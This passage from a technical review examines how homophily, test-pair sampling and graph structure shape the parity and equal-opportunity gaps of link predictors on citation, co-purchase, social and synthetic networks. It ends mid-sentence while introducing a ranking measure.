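| Cora variant | GAT | 54.9 ± 2.9 | 39.6 ± 4.1 |
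| Citeseer, reduced | GCN | 42.6 ± 3.7 | 27.9 ± 4.7 |
| Citeseer, reduced | GAT | 42.4 ± 2.8 | 26.4 ± 4.1 |
| PubMed | GCN | 43.9 ± 1.2 | 13.2 ± 1.4 |
| PubMed | GAT | 42.3 ± 1.7 | 23.2 ± 1.9 |

Much of the difference from Kose and Shen's figures probably arises because Spinelli and colleagues averaged yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. They define the parity gap as a difference in selection rates, which suggests they used decisions. Their equalized-odds results for the 28 pair types in the Cora variant also suggest this. The gap between the highest and lowest type was 100.0 points in all ten runs, so in every run the model accepted all the links (or all the non-links) of one pair type and none of another. Averages of probabilities would almost never be exactly 1 and 0, but averages of decisions easily can be when a pair type has only a few test pairs.

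The studies also differ in the number of layers, the versions of the networks and the accuracy of the models. Spinelli and colleagues' AUC was between 86% and 88% on the two smaller networks, well below Kose and Shen's.

The comparison is more direct on PubMed, where Liu, Chen and Imani (2024), in *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement*, used the same 19,717 articles and the same kind of attribute. Their untreated variational graph autoencoder had a parity gap of about 20.8 points, less than half the gap Spinelli and colleagues found for either model. Published gaps therefore don't reliably show which of two models is fairer unless the same study measured both.

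Liu and colleagues also tested Node2vec, which learns each node's representation from random walks along the links and doesn't use node features. Its gap on PubMed was 19.1 points, close to the autoencoder's. This suggests that links alone can produce a large gap, without word features or neighbourhood averaging. However, the standard deviation over ten runs was 11.9 points, so the two gaps may be close by coincidence.

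Model design can also affect one measure with little effect on the other. On PubMed, Spinelli and colleagues' two models had almost the same parity gap, but the GAT's equalized-odds gap was ten points larger than the other model's.

### How the choice of test pairs changes the gap

The parity gap averages over linked and unlinked pairs, so it depends on how many of each are in the test set. Researchers rarely test all the unlinked pairs in a network as sparse as Cora, and often draw a random sample of them equal in number to the test links.

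Take a test with 100 links and 100 non-links from Cora:

| Pairs | Links | Non-links | Share with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-category | 81 | 18 | 82% |
| Cross-category | 19 | 82 | 19% |

In this test, a perfect predictor gives within-category pairs an average score of 0.82 and cross-category pairs an average score of 0.19, so its parity gap is 63 points even though its equal-opportunity gap is zero.

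The 81 links represent Cora's edge homophily. The 18 non-links represent the chance that two random articles share a category, which depends on category sizes. The first of two rough estimates supporting this figure is the 17% calculated earlier from assortativity, which counts link ends instead of articles.

The second comes from the conference version of the FairWire paper, where Kose and Shen list, for each of Cora's seven categories, the average number of within-category links per article divided by the category's size. The values run from 0.0035 to 0.0174. If articles in every category had 3.2 within-category links on average, as they do across the whole network, the categories would contain between about 180 and 910 articles. These sizes add up to about 2,790, close to the true total of 2,708, and with them two random articles would share a category 19% of the time. Using 17% or 19%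 instead of 18% changes the perfect predictor's gap by only about one point.

The number of non-links matters far more:

| Random non-links per link | Perfect predictor's parity gap on Cora |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 points |
| 10 | 29 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 693 (all pairs) | 0.6 points |

The gap also depends on which non-links the researcher chooses. If 81% of them were within-category, the same share as among the links, half of the pairs in each row of the earlier table would have a link and the perfect predictor's gap would be zero.

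Kose and Shen define the parity gap over pairs of nodes drawn uniformly from the whole network, which corresponds to the last row. But in one experiment they describe measuring AUC and both gaps on a test set, without stating how many non-links it contained or how they chose them. It seems more likely that they used a sampled test set, but they don't confirm this.

The 27-point gap on Cora means very different things under the two possibilities. If the scores are averaged over all pairs, the average comes almost entirely from unlinked pairs, because fewer than one within-category pair in 150 has a link. The gap would then reflect a strong preference for shared categories, with unlinked articles in the same category scoring about 27 points higher than unlinked articles in different categories.

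With equal numbers of links and non-links, there may be no such preference. Suppose a model gives unlinked pairs an average score of 0.50, whether or not they share a category. This is a natural value, because $\sigma$ returns 0.50 when the inner product is zero. Suppose also that true within-category links average 0.90 and true cross-category links 0.81. The overall averages are then

$$0.82\times0.90+0.18\times0.50=0.83$$

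for within-category pairs and

$$0.19\times0.81+0.81\times0.50=0.56$$

for cross-category pairs. The parity gap is 27 points and the equal-opportunity gap is 9, which are the figures for Cora. These scores are invented, and a real model probably does give some advantage to unlinked pairs in the same category, because their articles use similar words. But the published figures are compatible with no advantage at all.

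The average score difference measured only among unlinked pairs would distinguish the two cases, but Kose and Shen do not report it. Li and colleagues included it in their experiments, according to the ICLR blog post on their paper.

### Reproducing homophily or amplifying it

A model that scores within-category pairs higher may only be reproducing the pattern in the data. Showing that it amplifies homophily requires a standard for how large the difference should be. The blog post describes a suitable criterion called sufficiency, which requires within-group and cross-group pairs with the same score to be equally likely to have a link. If the scores are also accurate probabilities, the average score for each class of pairs equals the share of those pairs that have a link. The parity gap then equals the difference between those shares, which is 63 points in the balanced Cora test.

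This holds for both accurate and inaccurate models. A crude predictor that uses only the categories, scoring every within-category pair 0.82 and every cross-category pair 0.19, also has a parity gap of 63 points. Its AUC is 81.5%, so in a balanced test the categories alone provide much of the accuracy that a GCN achieves on Cora.

By this definition, a model amplifies homophily only if its parity gap is larger than the difference in link rates among the tested pairs. For balanced tests, that difference is about 63 points on Cora, 53 on Citeseer, 64 on Amazon Photo and 48 on Amazon Computers. These estimates assume that random pairs share a category as often as random link ends do. The Amazon Computers estimate is the least certain because a few categories hold a large part of that network's links. Each of Kose and Shen's measured gaps is roughly half as large as the corresponding estimate.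 If their tests were balanced, the models' scores understated the difference between the two classes of pairs.

If they averaged over all pairs instead, the measured gap on Cora was more than 40 times the difference in link rates. Even this would not be clear evidence of amplification, because a model that gives unrelated articles a score of 0.50 does not produce usable probabilities for so sparse a network, and the differences between its average scores are inflated too.

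Odds would allow a fairer comparison, because the odds ratio doesn't depend on how many random non-links are drawn. In Cora, the odds of a link are about 19 times higher for a within-category pair than for a cross-category pair, both in the balanced test and in the whole network. Comparing this with the odds ratio in the predictions would require the average score for each class of pairs, but Kose and Shen publish only the difference between the two averages.

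The equal-opportunity gap does not show amplification either. The crude predictor gives true within-category links a score of 0.82 and true cross-category links 0.19, so its gap is 63 points even though its scores are correct as probabilities. Any model with incomplete information will tend to have such a gap if it uses shared category as evidence for a link, because true cross-category links are exceptions to the pattern. The gaps of 5.5 to 9.1 points show that the models do worse on true cross-category links, but not that they exaggerate the pattern.

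These conflicts between measures are unavoidable because, according to the blog post, parity, equal scores given the true outcome, and sufficiency exclude one another except in degenerate cases. Parity can also hide poor predictions. In the post's example, a model that predicts within-group links accurately at some rate, and picks cross-group links at random at the same rate, has no parity gap.

### Models trained on generated copies of the networks

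Kose and Shen ran one direct test of amplification on a different kind of model, a diffusion model that generates artificial graphs. An organisation that cannot publish a real network for privacy reasons might publish an artificial one with similar properties. During training, a noise process adds and deletes links at random, and a neural network learns to recover the original graph. The trained network can then turn random noise into a new graph, including node features.

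Kose and Shen used an existing diffusion model, GraphMaker, to generate ten copies of each network. They trained link predictors on the copies and tested them on the real network, using the same test set they used for a predictor trained on real data.

| Network | AUC, real → copies (%) | Parity gap, real → copies | Equal-opportunity gap, real → copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94.9 → 87.3 | 27.7 → 35.7 ± 1.7 | 11.5 → 13.3 ± 0.8 |
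| Citeseer | 95.8 → 92.2 | 29.1 → 37.6 ± 1.3 | 9.5 → 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon Photo | 96.9 → 94.5 | 32.6 → 33.5 ± 0.3 | 8.2 → 10.0 ± 0.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 96.1 → 94.0 | 22.9 → 23.6 ± 0.6 | 4.6 → 6.2 ± 0.5 |

Since both predictors are tested on the same pairs, the sampling problem doesn't affect the direction of the change. Kose and Shen conclude that generation amplifies bias on all four networks. For the parity gap, the evidence is good on the citation networks, where the gap grew by eight points or more. On the co-purchase networks it grew by less than one point, about as much as it varied between splits in the main experiment. In that experiment, models trained on the real Amazon Computers network had an average gap of 23.7 points, slightly above the figure for the generated copies here. The equal-opportunity gap grew more clearly on the two co-purchase networks, by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

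The larger increases may come from structure that the generated graphs failed to reproduce. Kose and Shen compared the clustering of the real and generated graphs, or how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. For Cora, the distance between the real and generated clustering was 23, hardly better than the 24 for a graph with links placed at random. For Citeseer, it was 14 in both cases. For Amazon Photo, it was only 1.4, compared with 40 for the random graph.

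The parity gap grew substantially on the two networks whose local structure the generator failed to reproduce, and barely on the one whose structure it did reproduce. The paper gives no such figures for Amazon Computers. A plausible explanation is that the copies of Cora and Citeseer kept the tendency of articles to cite their own category but lost much of the detail about which articles cite which, so a predictor trained on them would have to rely more on the category. The fall in AUC fits this explanation, but three networks are too few to confirm it.

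Another possibility is that the copies contained a larger share of within-category links than the originals. Most links in the generated Cora graph that Kose and Shen picture are within-category, but so are most links in the real network, and they give no edge homophily for the copies. Either way, the experiment is evidence that generating a network can widen the gap, but not that an ordinary GNN trained on real data amplifies the homophily in that data.

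### Whether a category is a sensitive attribute

Kose and Shen describe sensitive attributes as those "protected by anti-discrimination laws or social norms" and name ethnicity and religion as examples. An article's topic does not fit this description, since no law or social norm forbids authors from preferring to cite work on their own subject, and a shared subject is one of the best reasons to cite anything. Using topic categories as sensitive attributes is nonetheless well established. Pal's *Fair-B-PG* (2024), a test data collection, lists Cora among the five networks that research on fair link prediction predominantly uses, along with networks of social media users and political blogs.

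Kose and Shen give two practical reasons. Earlier papers, including those by Li and colleagues and Spinelli and colleagues, used article category in the same way. Kose and Shen also wanted attributes with more than two values, because most earlier work had considered only two groups. These networks have the further advantage of revealing no one's religion or ethnicity. Kose and Shen don't give this as a reason, but they mention elsewhere that sharing people's sensitive attributes raises privacy concerns.

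None of this shows that a parity gap between topics is unfair. The blog post's objections to dyadic fairness concern people, but several apply even more strongly to articles. One is that parity ignores any association between group membership and the existence of a link. In a social network, this association may be an injustice that a model should not repeat. In a citation network, much of it exists because articles on the same subject are relevant to each other. A recommender with no parity gap would have to score articles on unrelated subjects as highly, on average, as articles on the reader's own subject.

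The blog post also argues that same-group links can be valuable. Marginalised communities often rely on safe spaces online, and some of their members use them to find people who share their identity. Recommending hostile users or news sources to them to achieve parity could do serious harm. This concern doesn't apply to articles, but it shows that more cross-group links are not always better, even when the attribute is clearly sensitive.

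Another difficulty with Cora and similar networks is that the article category is also the class label that most other research on these data tries to predict. A GNN is good at that task if its representations separate the categories, which fairness research treats as bias. Spinelli and colleagues consider a node representation fair if a classifier can't use it to predict the sensitive attribute better than chance. This is a reasonable aim for gender or ethnicity, but for article category it would require a representation that contains no usable information about the article's field.

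Categories are convenient for experiments partly because they lack the problems of human attributes. According to the blog post, the usual fairness measures assume that a sensitive attribute is known, measurable, discrete and unchanging, and each assumption can fail for people. Someone may not disclose a disability, and gender identity may change or fit none of the available options. In Cora, every article has exactly one of seven labels, and the label never changes. Success on Cora therefore doesn't show that a method can handle incomplete or disputed labels, which would probably be among the first problems in a real social network.

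Links between fields can still matter, because a researcher who depends on automatic recommendations may miss a useful method from another field if the model ranks it too low. Similarly, a shop would like to suggest a tripod to someone buying a camera, even if the two are in different categories. But these are concerns about recommendation quality, and parity is a poor measure of that because many cross-category pairs should get low scores.

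The equal-opportunity gap suits this purpose better because someone judged each true cross-category citation to be worth making, and customers did buy the linked products together. If such links score 5.5 to 9.1 points below within-category links, the model predicts them less well, whether or not the category is sensitive. *FairLP*, by Yanying Li, Wang and colleagues, similarly measures the difference in prediction accuracy between within-group and cross-group links for demographic groups in social networks. Neither measure penalises a model for failing to suggest a relevant article in another field that nobody has cited, because the missing citation counts as a correct non-link.

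### Gaps for attributes of people

Liu and colleagues applied the same untreated models to networks where the sensitive attribute is a topic and to networks where it is a property of people, so the two can be compared. In DBLP, a network of computer scientists, the nodes are authors from eight conferences, the links are joint papers and the sensitive attribute is the continent of the author's institution. In samples from Google+ and Facebook, the sensitive attribute is the user's gender. All results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations. The two approximate values are calculated from the percentage reductions that Liu and colleagues report for their remedy.

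| Network | Attribute | Parity gap, autoencoder | Parity gap, Node2vec | Equal-opportunity gap, Node2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | topic | about 20.8 | 19.1 ± 11.9 | 20.3 ± 8.7 |
| DBLP | continent | 7.4 ± 4.0 | 8.4 ± 5.3 | 7.2 ± 4.4 |
| Google+ | gender | about 6.4 | 7.9 ± 4.7 | 9.4 ± 3.2 |
| Facebook | gender | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 1.7 ± 1.4 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

The parity gap for topic is more than twice that for continent and about ten times that for gender on Facebook. Weaker homophily is a likely explanation for the smaller gaps, since friendships are unlikely to follow gender as closely as citations follow subject, but Liu and colleagues don't report how homophilous the networks are. The large standard deviations also make the smaller differences uncertain. Even so, the results suggest that gaps from citation networks are a poor guide to how unequally a model would treat people.

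A smaller gap can still be more serious. Researchers on the same continent may find it easier to collaborate because they share a language, time zone or funding source, so some of DBLP's homophily has practical causes. But an author's continent is a much weaker reason to recommend a collaborator than an article's topic is to recommend a citation. If a service used these scores to suggest co-authors, a gap of seven or eight points could mean that researchers on poorly connected continents miss opportunities to collaborate.

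## Experiments on generated graphs: how much homophily explains

Comparing real networks can't show how much of a gap comes from homophily, because the networks also differ in other ways. The four citation and co-purchase networks that Kose and Shen tested differ in density, vocabulary and the number and sizes of their categories, while their edge homophily only ranges from 0.74 to 0.83. With generated graphs, researchers can change homophily and keep the other settings fixed. In *TopoFair*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) trained link predictors on more than 3,000 such graphs. Homophily accounted for most of the variation in the gaps, but graphs with similar homophily could still have different gaps.

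### Why real networks can't separate the causes

Homophily and group size together affect how many links each group has. Karimi, Génois and colleagues showed this in *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) with a model of a growing network. Each new node links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to their degree, multiplied by $q$ if the two nodes are in the same group and by $1-q$ if they aren't. A minority with 20% of the nodes gets 20% of the link ends at $q=0.5$, where group membership has no effect on linking. At $q=0.8$, their equations give it about 16%. At $q=1$, the groups separate completely and the share returns to 20%.

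Citation data show a similar pattern. Karimi and colleagues examined 1,853 articles on two topics in statistical mechanics, and articles on both topics strongly tended to cite others on the same topic. The smaller topic had 38% of the articles but a far smaller share of the most-linked ones. Unequal topic sizes and homophily therefore tend to come with unequal degrees. Subramonian and colleagues found that degree affects scores separately.

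Real networks also cover only part of the possible range of homophily. In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used a sample of Pokec, a Slovakian social network, with region as the sensitive attribute. For 98.5% of the users in the sample, more than 60% of nearby links joined people from the same region. A network like this provides almost no evidence about how a model treats people in mixed neighbourhoods.

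Generated graphs have also changed conclusions about accuracy. *GraphWorld* (2022) describes tests on over a million generated graphs for each of three tasks, including link prediction, in which the ranking of models changed sharply on graphs unlike the standard datasets. According to *Position* (2025), few researchers adopted the system, partly because its tasks were synthetic. That objection is partly justified, since a result from generated graphs applies to real networks only if the generator reproduces the properties that affect the result.

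### A generator with adjustable homophily

Marey and colleagues' generator starts with a small star-shaped network and adds nodes one at a time. A new node $u$ chooses an existing node $v$ with a probability proportional to

$$\deg(v)+\begin{cases}e^{\beta}-1 & \text{if } u \text{ and } v \text{ are in the same group,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term produces preferential attachment, and the same-group bonus produces homophily. The bonus is zero at $\beta=0$ and 6.4 at $\beta=2$. At $\beta=2$, among nodes with four links, one from the same group is about 2.6 times as likely to be chosen as one from the other group. Among nodes with 50 links, the ratio is 1.13. Hubs in these networks therefore attract both groups, whereas in the model of Karimi and colleagues the ratio is the same at every degree.

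The same $\beta$ also produces less homophily in a denser network. For two equal groups, the simplest version of the generator gives an assortativity of about $b/(2d+b)$, where $d$ is the average degree and $b=e^\beta-1$ is the bonus. For $\beta=2$, this is 0.33 if nodes have 6.5 links on average, but 0.10 if they have 28.6. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network's density.

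Marey and colleagues prove that expected assortativity rises with $\beta$. The printed proof mistakenly squares each pair type's share of the links instead of each group's share of link ends, so its formula gives 1/3 rather than 0 for two equal groups linked at random. The argument still works with the correct formula. In simulations with equal groups, assortativity rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off.

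A second parameter, $\alpha$, sets the share of nodes in one of the two groups. Two optional features make the networks more realistic. A new node can first link to an "anchor" and then choose its other partners from the anchor's surroundings, much as people meet the friends of a friend. The number of links per new node can also vary randomly around a fixed average.

Marey and colleagues fitted these settings to three real networks:

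| Use case | Network | Groups | Nodes | Assortativity, real → generated | Average degree, real → generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | political blogs | left or right | 1,222 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 27.4 → 28.6 |
| Friendship | Facebook friends | gender | 1,034 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 52 → 33 |
| Collab | co-authors on the research archive HAL | gender | 860 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 6.1 → 6.5 |

The paper says the generated graphs reproduce the degrees well in all three cases, but the generated Friendship network has over a third fewer links per person than the real one.

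For each use case, they then kept the fitted settings and varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ over a 32-by-32 grid, which gave 1,024 graphs. They trained three ordinary predictors on each graph: a GCN, Node2vec, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses a matrix into a few numbers per node. The appendix labels the gaps "SP@10" and "EO@10", so they probably come from the top ten suggestions. The gap sizes are therefore not comparable with Kose and Shen's.

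### Fourteen measures of structure

To describe each graph, Marey and colleagues collected 14 measures of structural bias. Ten compare the average of some node property between the groups. For most of these, the formula is

$$\omega_M=\frac{\bar M_0-\bar M_1}{\bar M},$$

where $\bar M_0$ and $\bar M_1$ are the averages of property $M$ in the two groups and $\bar M$ is the average over all nodes. The property can be degree, closeness to all other nodes, or the number of shortest paths that pass through a node. It can also be the diversity of a node's neighbours, which is 1 if they divide equally between the groups and 0 if they all belong to one group.

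These measures can favour different groups in the same network. In the six-article graph from the beginning, articles in category A have 2.33 links on average and those in B have 1.67, so A has an advantage of 0.33 in degree. But B has an advantage of 0.40 in neighbourhood diversity, because its article 4 has one neighbour in each category, while article 3, the only one in A with a cross-group link, has two neighbours in A and one in B.

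The other four measures describe the graph as a whole. The first is assortativity, and the second is the average distance between nodes from different groups. The third compares how unequally degrees are distributed within each group, which indicates whether the hubs are concentrated in one group. The fourth, information unfairness, compares how easily information spreads by random walk between nodes of each pair type.

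### How well structure predicts the gaps

Marey and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's gaps from the 14 measures. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between graphs that the predictions account for, and how much of that $R^2$ can be reached with assortativity alone. The ranges below cover the three link predictors.

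| Use case | Gap | $R^2$ with all measures | Share of that $R^2$ reached by assortativity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | parity | 0.99–1.00 | 93–97% |
| Opinion | equal opportunity | 0.91–0.93 | 89–95% |
| Friendship | parity | 0.99 | 81–89% |
| Friendship | equal opportunity | 0.97 | 95–97% |
| Collab | parity | 0.99–1.00 | 83–95% |
| Collab | equal opportunity | 0.93–0.96 | 97% |

Assortativity alone has an $R^2$ of about 0.80 or higher in every case, and the lowest value is for SVD on the Friendship graphs. Adding the other measures improves the fit most for the parity gap in the Friendship and Collab graphs. For the GCN on the Friendship graphs, the difference in neighbourhood diversity was a more important predictor of the parity gap than assortativity.

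The high totals are less surprising given that the graphs within a use case differ only in $\alpha$, $\beta$ and chance. If the gap changes smoothly with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a flexible regression can predict it from any set of measures that reveals their values. The result shows that structure largely determines the gap within each family of graphs, but not that the same measures would predict the gap in a network that grew by another process.

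The share of the variation in the gaps that homophily explains also depends on how much homophily varies. Marey and colleagues varied it widely, so it could affect the gaps a lot. The four citation and co-purchase networks differ much less in homophily, so other differences between them can matter more. This may be why their parity gaps don't follow homophily closely.

### Different gaps at similar homophily

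Marey and colleagues also tested whether the remaining measures matter once assortativity is taken into account. They used a smaller grid of 16 by 16 settings, or 256 graphs per use case, because this test included six methods designed to reduce gaps, and training them all on the full grid would have taken too much computation. They converted the gaps, the structural measures and assortativity to ranks, removed the part of each gap and structural measure that assortativity predicts, and correlated the remainders. To judge significance, they shuffled whole graphs, which kept the results of different models on the same graph together.

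They focused on neighbourhood diversity, hub concentration and information unfairness. All three correlated significantly with the parity gap in the expected direction. Graphs with more structural inequality had larger gaps, whichever method made the predictions. The correlations with the equal-opportunity gap changed sign between models and use cases.

Assortativity alone can't determine the parity gap, partly because it only describes direct links. The gap averages over pairs at every distance. *k-hop Fairness*, by the same lead author, shows this by splitting the gap into a sum over distances. Two networks with the same share of within-group links can differ in how far apart their groups are, and the scores of distant pairs may reflect this.

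Group size is another reason, and it complicates the test. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of links and random non-links, assortativity is 0.5 and both groups have the same average degree. If the groups are equally large, a perfect predictor has a parity gap of 27 points. If one group has 90% of the nodes, the gap falls to 19 points at the same assortativity. In the generated graphs, however, the measured gaps grew with the imbalance, so the effect of group size evidently depends on the model and the measure.

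Because the generator has only two varying parameters, graphs with similar assortativity differ mainly in group size. Marey and colleagues say that neighbourhood diversity responds strongly to group size. The other two measures probably depend on it too, so all three correlations with the parity gap could reflect one cause. The test is good evidence that homophily alone is an incomplete description, but it doesn't establish that hub concentration, for example, would widen the gap if group sizes stayed the same. An analysis that also controlled for $\alpha$ would help settle this. Marey and colleagues acknowledge that a full causal treatment would require further assumptions.

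### Which remedies failed on which structure

In each use case, the gaps of the six fairness methods varied much more across the 256 graphs than their accuracy did. A method can therefore stay accurate on a new network but no longer reduce the gap. Marey and colleagues attribute these failures to mismatches between the method and the graph's structure.

The Opinion graphs consist of two camps, each with its own hubs, and few links between them. Methods that learn from random walks did badly because a walk rarely leaves the camp where it starts, so the model learns little about links between camps. Three methods had both higher accuracy and smaller parity gaps. DeBayes corrects for the influence of hubs, MORAL trains a separate model on cross-group links, and FLIP uses an adversary to remove group information from the representations.

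In the Collab graphs, the main problem was the long average distance between groups, which again hurt methods that use random walks. DeBayes was the only method to improve both gaps without an unnecessary loss of accuracy. Marey and colleagues attribute FairAdj's loss of accuracy to its changes to the link weights, and MORAL's to each of its models using only some of the links.

The Friendship graphs had no dominant problem. Degrees were balanced, the groups were intertwined and assortativity never exceeded 0.5. FLIP and CrossWalk, which adjusts the random walks, had the smallest gaps, but FLIP had a lower AUC and CrossWalk had fewer correct links among its top ten suggestions.

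These explanations are plausible, but Marey and colleagues inferred them from how the methods work. A direct test would remove one component at a time, such as DeBayes's correction for hubs, and measure whether the advantage disappears. The experiments also cover only three types of structure, which differ in several ways at once. MORAL's trouble with the Collab graphs, for instance, may be due to sparsity, since the fitted Collab network has about 2,800 links to divide between three models, whereas the Opinion network has about 17,500. The division would be much finer on Cora, where roughly 1,000 cross-category links belong to 21 pair types, an average of fewer than 50 each.

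### An earlier study of node classification

Loveland and colleagues had already used generated graphs to study homophily and fairness in 2022, but for node classification rather than link prediction. Their models predicted a class for each node, such as an occupation, and they measured the gap between two groups in how often the model assigned the favourable class. Each node therefore had both a class and a sensitive attribute, with a separate level of homophily for each.

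They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 links, setting each kind of homophily to one of five values between 0.1 and 0.9. For each of the 25 combinations, they made ten graphs and trained every model three times on each graph. Some models, including the GCN, mix a node's own features with those of its neighbours. Others, designed for networks with little homophily, mostly keep them separate.

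Models that mix the features had the largest gaps in neighbourhoods where one group dominated, especially where class homophily and group homophily differed. Models that keep the features separate had smaller gaps in almost every kind of neighbourhood, without losing accuracy. The advantage was less consistent on real data. On a network of basketball players, the parity gap fell from 0.08 to 0.04, but the equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.06 to 0.11. Loveland and colleagues considered that network, which has only 403 players, too small for firm conclusions.

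In another experiment, Loveland and colleagues weakened the link between features and group. They drew the features from normal distributions with a different centre for each group, and moved the centres closer together. At a quarter of the original distance, most gaps in the models that mix features stayed the same or shrank by only a few percentage points.

The condition that Jiang and colleagues derived for averaging offers an explanation. With 20 links per node and a homophily of 0.9, one round of averaging multiplies the squared distance between groups, relative to their spread, by about 14. Reducing the distance to a quarter divides the same quantity by 16, so after averaging, the weakened features separate the groups almost as well as the original features did before averaging. A GCN for link prediction averages features in a similar way, so removing the words that most clearly identify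 an article's category might achieve little if the remaining words still contain a weak signal.

The finding about diverging homophily doesn't transfer as easily, because when article category is the sensitive attribute in Cora, there is no separate class label whose homophily could differ from that of the category. The closest parallel is an article that mostly cites other categories in a network where most articles don't. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) studied such nodes, again in node classification. Unfairness was up to 24% higher on real networks and 30% higher on partly rewired ones when these nodes were common in the test data but rare in training.

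### Distance from citation and co-purchase networks

None of Marey and colleagues' three use cases is a citation or co-purchase network. The Opinion network comes closest to Cora in assortativity, but it has seven times as many links per node. The observed Collab network is nearly as sparse as Cora but has little homophily. The grid partly fills this gap with Collab graphs generated at higher $\beta$, but nobody has checked whether these graphs resemble citation data.

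The generator also produces only links and group labels, with no node features such as the words in an article or a product review. This is a serious omission for attributed graphs, because the experiments can't show how much of a gap comes from features or from their interaction with the links.

A single $\beta$ applies to both groups, although their preferences can differ. In the physics citations that Karimi and colleagues studied, estimated homophily was 0.8 for one topic and 1 for the other. They also warn that assortativity can hide such differences, because a minority that prefers the majority and a majority that prefers itself can together give a value near zero. Other generators let homophily differ by group. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) introduced such a generator for directed networks, and Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues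 used it in *Link recommendations* (2022) to simulate repeated suggestions. In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues tested MORAL on graphs with different homophily in each group. Marey and colleagues' graphs are undirected, so they can't represent a field that cites another without being cited in return.

The restriction to two groups may matter most. With two groups, every cross-group link leads to the same other group, whereas with seven categories the links can spread evenly or concentrate on a few related fields. In the earlier example of five categories in a ring, such concentration produced a parity gap even though assortativity was zero. A two-group generator can't produce this effect, so experiments that use one may overestimate how much homophily explains in networks with many categories.

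## Tests of what the parity gap leaves out

The parity gap reduces all of a model's scores to two averages, so it can't show which groups the model favours, where the favoured links appear in a list of suggestions or how far apart the nodes they join are in the network. Several newer measures are meant to recover this information. Work on them has also exposed a disagreement about whether a fair model should reproduce the mix of links in a network or change it.

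### Pair types

The parity gap merges Cora's 28 pair types, or the 55 of Amazon Computers, into two groups, so a high average score for one pair type can offset a low one for another.

Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and a model represents each majority node by the single number 0.25 and each minority node by 1. The inner product is 0.0625 for two majority nodes, 1 for two minority nodes and 0.25 for a cross-group pair. Four in five within-group pairs are in the majority, so the within-group average is also 0.25 and the raw parity gap is zero. Yet pairs within the minority score 16 times as high as pairs within the majority. This can't happen with raw inner products if the groups are equally large.

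Oldenburg and colleagues note that with two groups, the within-group and cross-group averages can hide differences only among within-group pairs, since there is just one type of cross-group pair. With more groups, the averages can also hide a model's bias towards links between particular groups, such as two neighbouring research fields.

A measure for the stricter criterion of equality across all pair types comes from Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data*, who reconstruct unknown networks from measurements at their nodes. If $\bar a_{gh}$ is the average link weight between groups $g$ and $h$, and there are $G$ groups, their measure is

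$$R_G=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g\neq h}\big(\bar a_{gg}-\bar a_{gh}\big)^2.$$

This measure is zero only if all pair types have the same average. For the scores in the example, it is 0.30, although the parity gap is zero. Navarro and colleagues also define a version for single nodes, in which each node must have the same average link weight to every group. Group averages can miss a category where half of the members link only to each other and the other half only to outsiders, but this version would detect it.

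Spinelli and colleagues compared three ways of sorting node pairs on citation networks. The first uses the usual two classes. The second has one class per category and counts each pair in the classes of both its nodes. The third, the finest, has one class per pair type. With more than two classes, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the model predicts links. The table shows the results for one model, their GCN, in percentage points.

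| Classes | Parity gap, Cora variant | Parity gap, PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Within-category and cross-category | 53.5 | 43.9 |
| One per category | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| One per pair type | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The gap between categories is small because each category's average includes both within-category and cross-category pairs. If every category favoured its own members equally, this gap would be zero. The gap between pair types is the largest, but it compares only the highest and lowest rates, so it grows with the number of classes. If a model accepted half of all pairs regardless of type, and each of 28 types had 20 test pairs, chance alone would produce a gap of about 45 points. Spinelli and colleagues attribute the high figures for Cora to its many categories and to the fact that within-category links dominate. Both make some pair types rare, so part of the 88 points is probably noise.

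Reducing one of these gaps can widen another. On the Cora variant, the stronger setting of FairAdj, Li and colleagues' method for learning new link weights, reduced the two-class gap from 53.5 to 32.3 points, but the gap between categories rose from 13.6 to 23.0 points. On Citeseer, both gaps fell.

### Nodes that a GNN can't tell apart

Many remedies try to make node representations fair and assume that fair link scores will follow. In *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (AAAI 2026), Mattos, Lina and Silva argue that this can fail because ordinary GNNs can't distinguish some nodes. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test finds such nodes. It labels each node according to its features, then repeatedly replaces each label with a code for the node's own label and those of its neighbours. If two nodes still share a label when further rounds separate no more nodes, an ordinary GNN gives them the same representation.

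In the paper's example, nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ are in mirror-image positions relative to a node $v_1$ but belong to different groups, so one of the pairs $v_1$–$v_2$ and $v_1$–$v_3$ is within-group and the other is cross-group. A GNN gives both pairs almost the same score, and training can't raise one score without raising the other.

This limit is real but matters less in citation networks, because two articles rarely contain exactly the same words, so their features usually distinguish them. It is also hard to call equal scores for $v_2$ and $v_3$ unfair, since the model is ignoring the group. The argument shows only that a GNN may be unable to correct a disparity that arises elsewhere. The paper's experiments don't test how often this happens.

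### The order of the list

Mattos and colleagues point out that the parity gap ignores a pair's position in the ranking, although users mostly look at the top of the list. They want a measure that treats every pair type separately and gives higher positions more weight. They adopt normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), which Geyik and colleagues used in 2019 to assess the ranking of job candidates on LinkedIn.

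Let $\pi$ be the share of each pair type among the links of the observed network, and $\hat\pi_k$ the share of each type in the first $k$ places of the list. Then

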